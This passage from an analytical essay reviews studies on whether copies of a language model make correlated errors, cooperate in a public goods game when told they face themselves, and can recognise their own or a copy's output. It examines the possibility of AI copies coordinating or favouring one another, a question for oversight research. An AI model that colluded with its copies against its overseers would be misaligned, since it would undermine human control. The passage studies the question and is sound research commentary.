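Similar mistakes are also poor evidence of common ancestry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models agreed in 97% of those cases, but models from Google and the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed in 99.87%. Shared design and higher accuracy both raised agreement on average.

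*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) treats the errors in repeated answers from one model as largely independent, which seems to contradict these results. Its evidence is that taking the majority answer from many attempts raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Both findings can be true. A model that usually reasons correctly may slip at a different step each time, and a majority vote removes such slips but not errors that the weights produce every time, such as a badly wrong idea of some quantity. In the Fermi experiment, the errors that remained after subtracting the error common to a question were almost uncorrelated between answers, as this explanation predicts.

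Evidence from open-ended writing is less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to requests such as writing a metaphor about time. It reports that nearly all the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver. On average, the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models. If each model had its own style, they would all have come from one. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the metaphors and found one common image and many rarer ones. It also found that 20–32% of response pairs with different ideas met the original study's similarity threshold because they answered the same request. It is therefore uncertain how similar the models' responses are, and rewording the request can make them less similar.

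All these studies give models the same question at the same time, so they do not measure how much two instances diverge over weeks of separate work with separate notes.

### Whether copies act as if they share interests

Copies with the same tendencies can still compete. For example, two instances instructed to negotiate for different buyers have opposed tasks despite having the same weights. Unlike genes, AI models have not been selected for helping their own copies, so identical weights do not guarantee common goals.

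*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested cooperation with a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. With two players, each point contributed lowers the giver's total by 0.2 points and raises the other player's by 0.8. Hamilton's rule would favor contributing at any relatedness above 0.25, so a player that valued its copy's points as its own would contribute everything.

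In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Before some games, the researchers falsely told each model that it was playing against itself. The table shows how this changed the average contribution compared with games against "another AI agent":

| Model | Both told to favour the common good: study 1 | Study 2 | Both told to favour themselves: study 1 | Study 2 |
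|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Study 2 reworded the instructions, did not ask for reasoning, and did not repeat the opponent's name each round. All eight effects in the table shrank and three changed direction, so Long and Teplica understate the change when they describe the effects as slightly less pronounced. The models seem to have responded to the wording at least as much as to the supposed identity of their opponent.

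A third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. For each point contributed, the giver loses 0.6 points and the other three gain 1.2 in total, which raises the threshold to 0.5. Sonnet 4 instances instructed to favour the common good contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when told that they were playing themselves. Given the same information, Llama 4 instances with selfish instructions started withholding points earlier. With neutral instructions, Llama 4's contributions fell towards zero by the end, whether or not the researchers had told the instances who the others were.

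That last result is the clearest evidence against treating copies as one agent by default. Four instances with the same weights and instructions reached the worst outcome for the group. But points in a short game are not a lasting interest, and none of these models could gain copies by winning.

### Whether models can recognise a copy

A model cannot favour copies over strangers unless something identifies the copies. In the game, the researchers supplied the name. Without a name, a model would have to recognise a copy from its output, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed.

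*Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. If each model had written a tenth of the texts, always answering "no" would score 90%, and most models scored below that. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than guessing. By contrast, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) claims that models that have had further training after the initial stage recognise and react to their own output.

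*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests, whose results also varied. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could recognize their own text to some degree, and that fine-tuning could make them very good at it. Models that were better at this also preferred their own answers more strongly. Davidson and colleagues used different questions and found no consistent recognition, because models chose whichever answer seemed best.

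A model's preference for its own text is not yet a greenbeard, because rating a text highly does not help its author make more copies. The preference also need not involve recognition. A model may favour any text that resembles what it would have written, and because unrelated models write similar text, it would often favour theirs too.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also suggests how recognition might work. A model can compare a piece of text with traces of its own earlier processing, and so tell words it intended to write from words someone else inserted. This could help an instance identify its own output within one session, but not the output of another instance, whose processing left no such traces in the first.

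Even if copies could reliably recognize their model's style, they could not tell from it whether another copy's goals had changed. The student in the owl experiment, for example, might write much like its base model on most subjects. Developers can detect changes better than the copies can, because they can compare two files of weights and find every difference, though they may still be unable to tell what a difference does.
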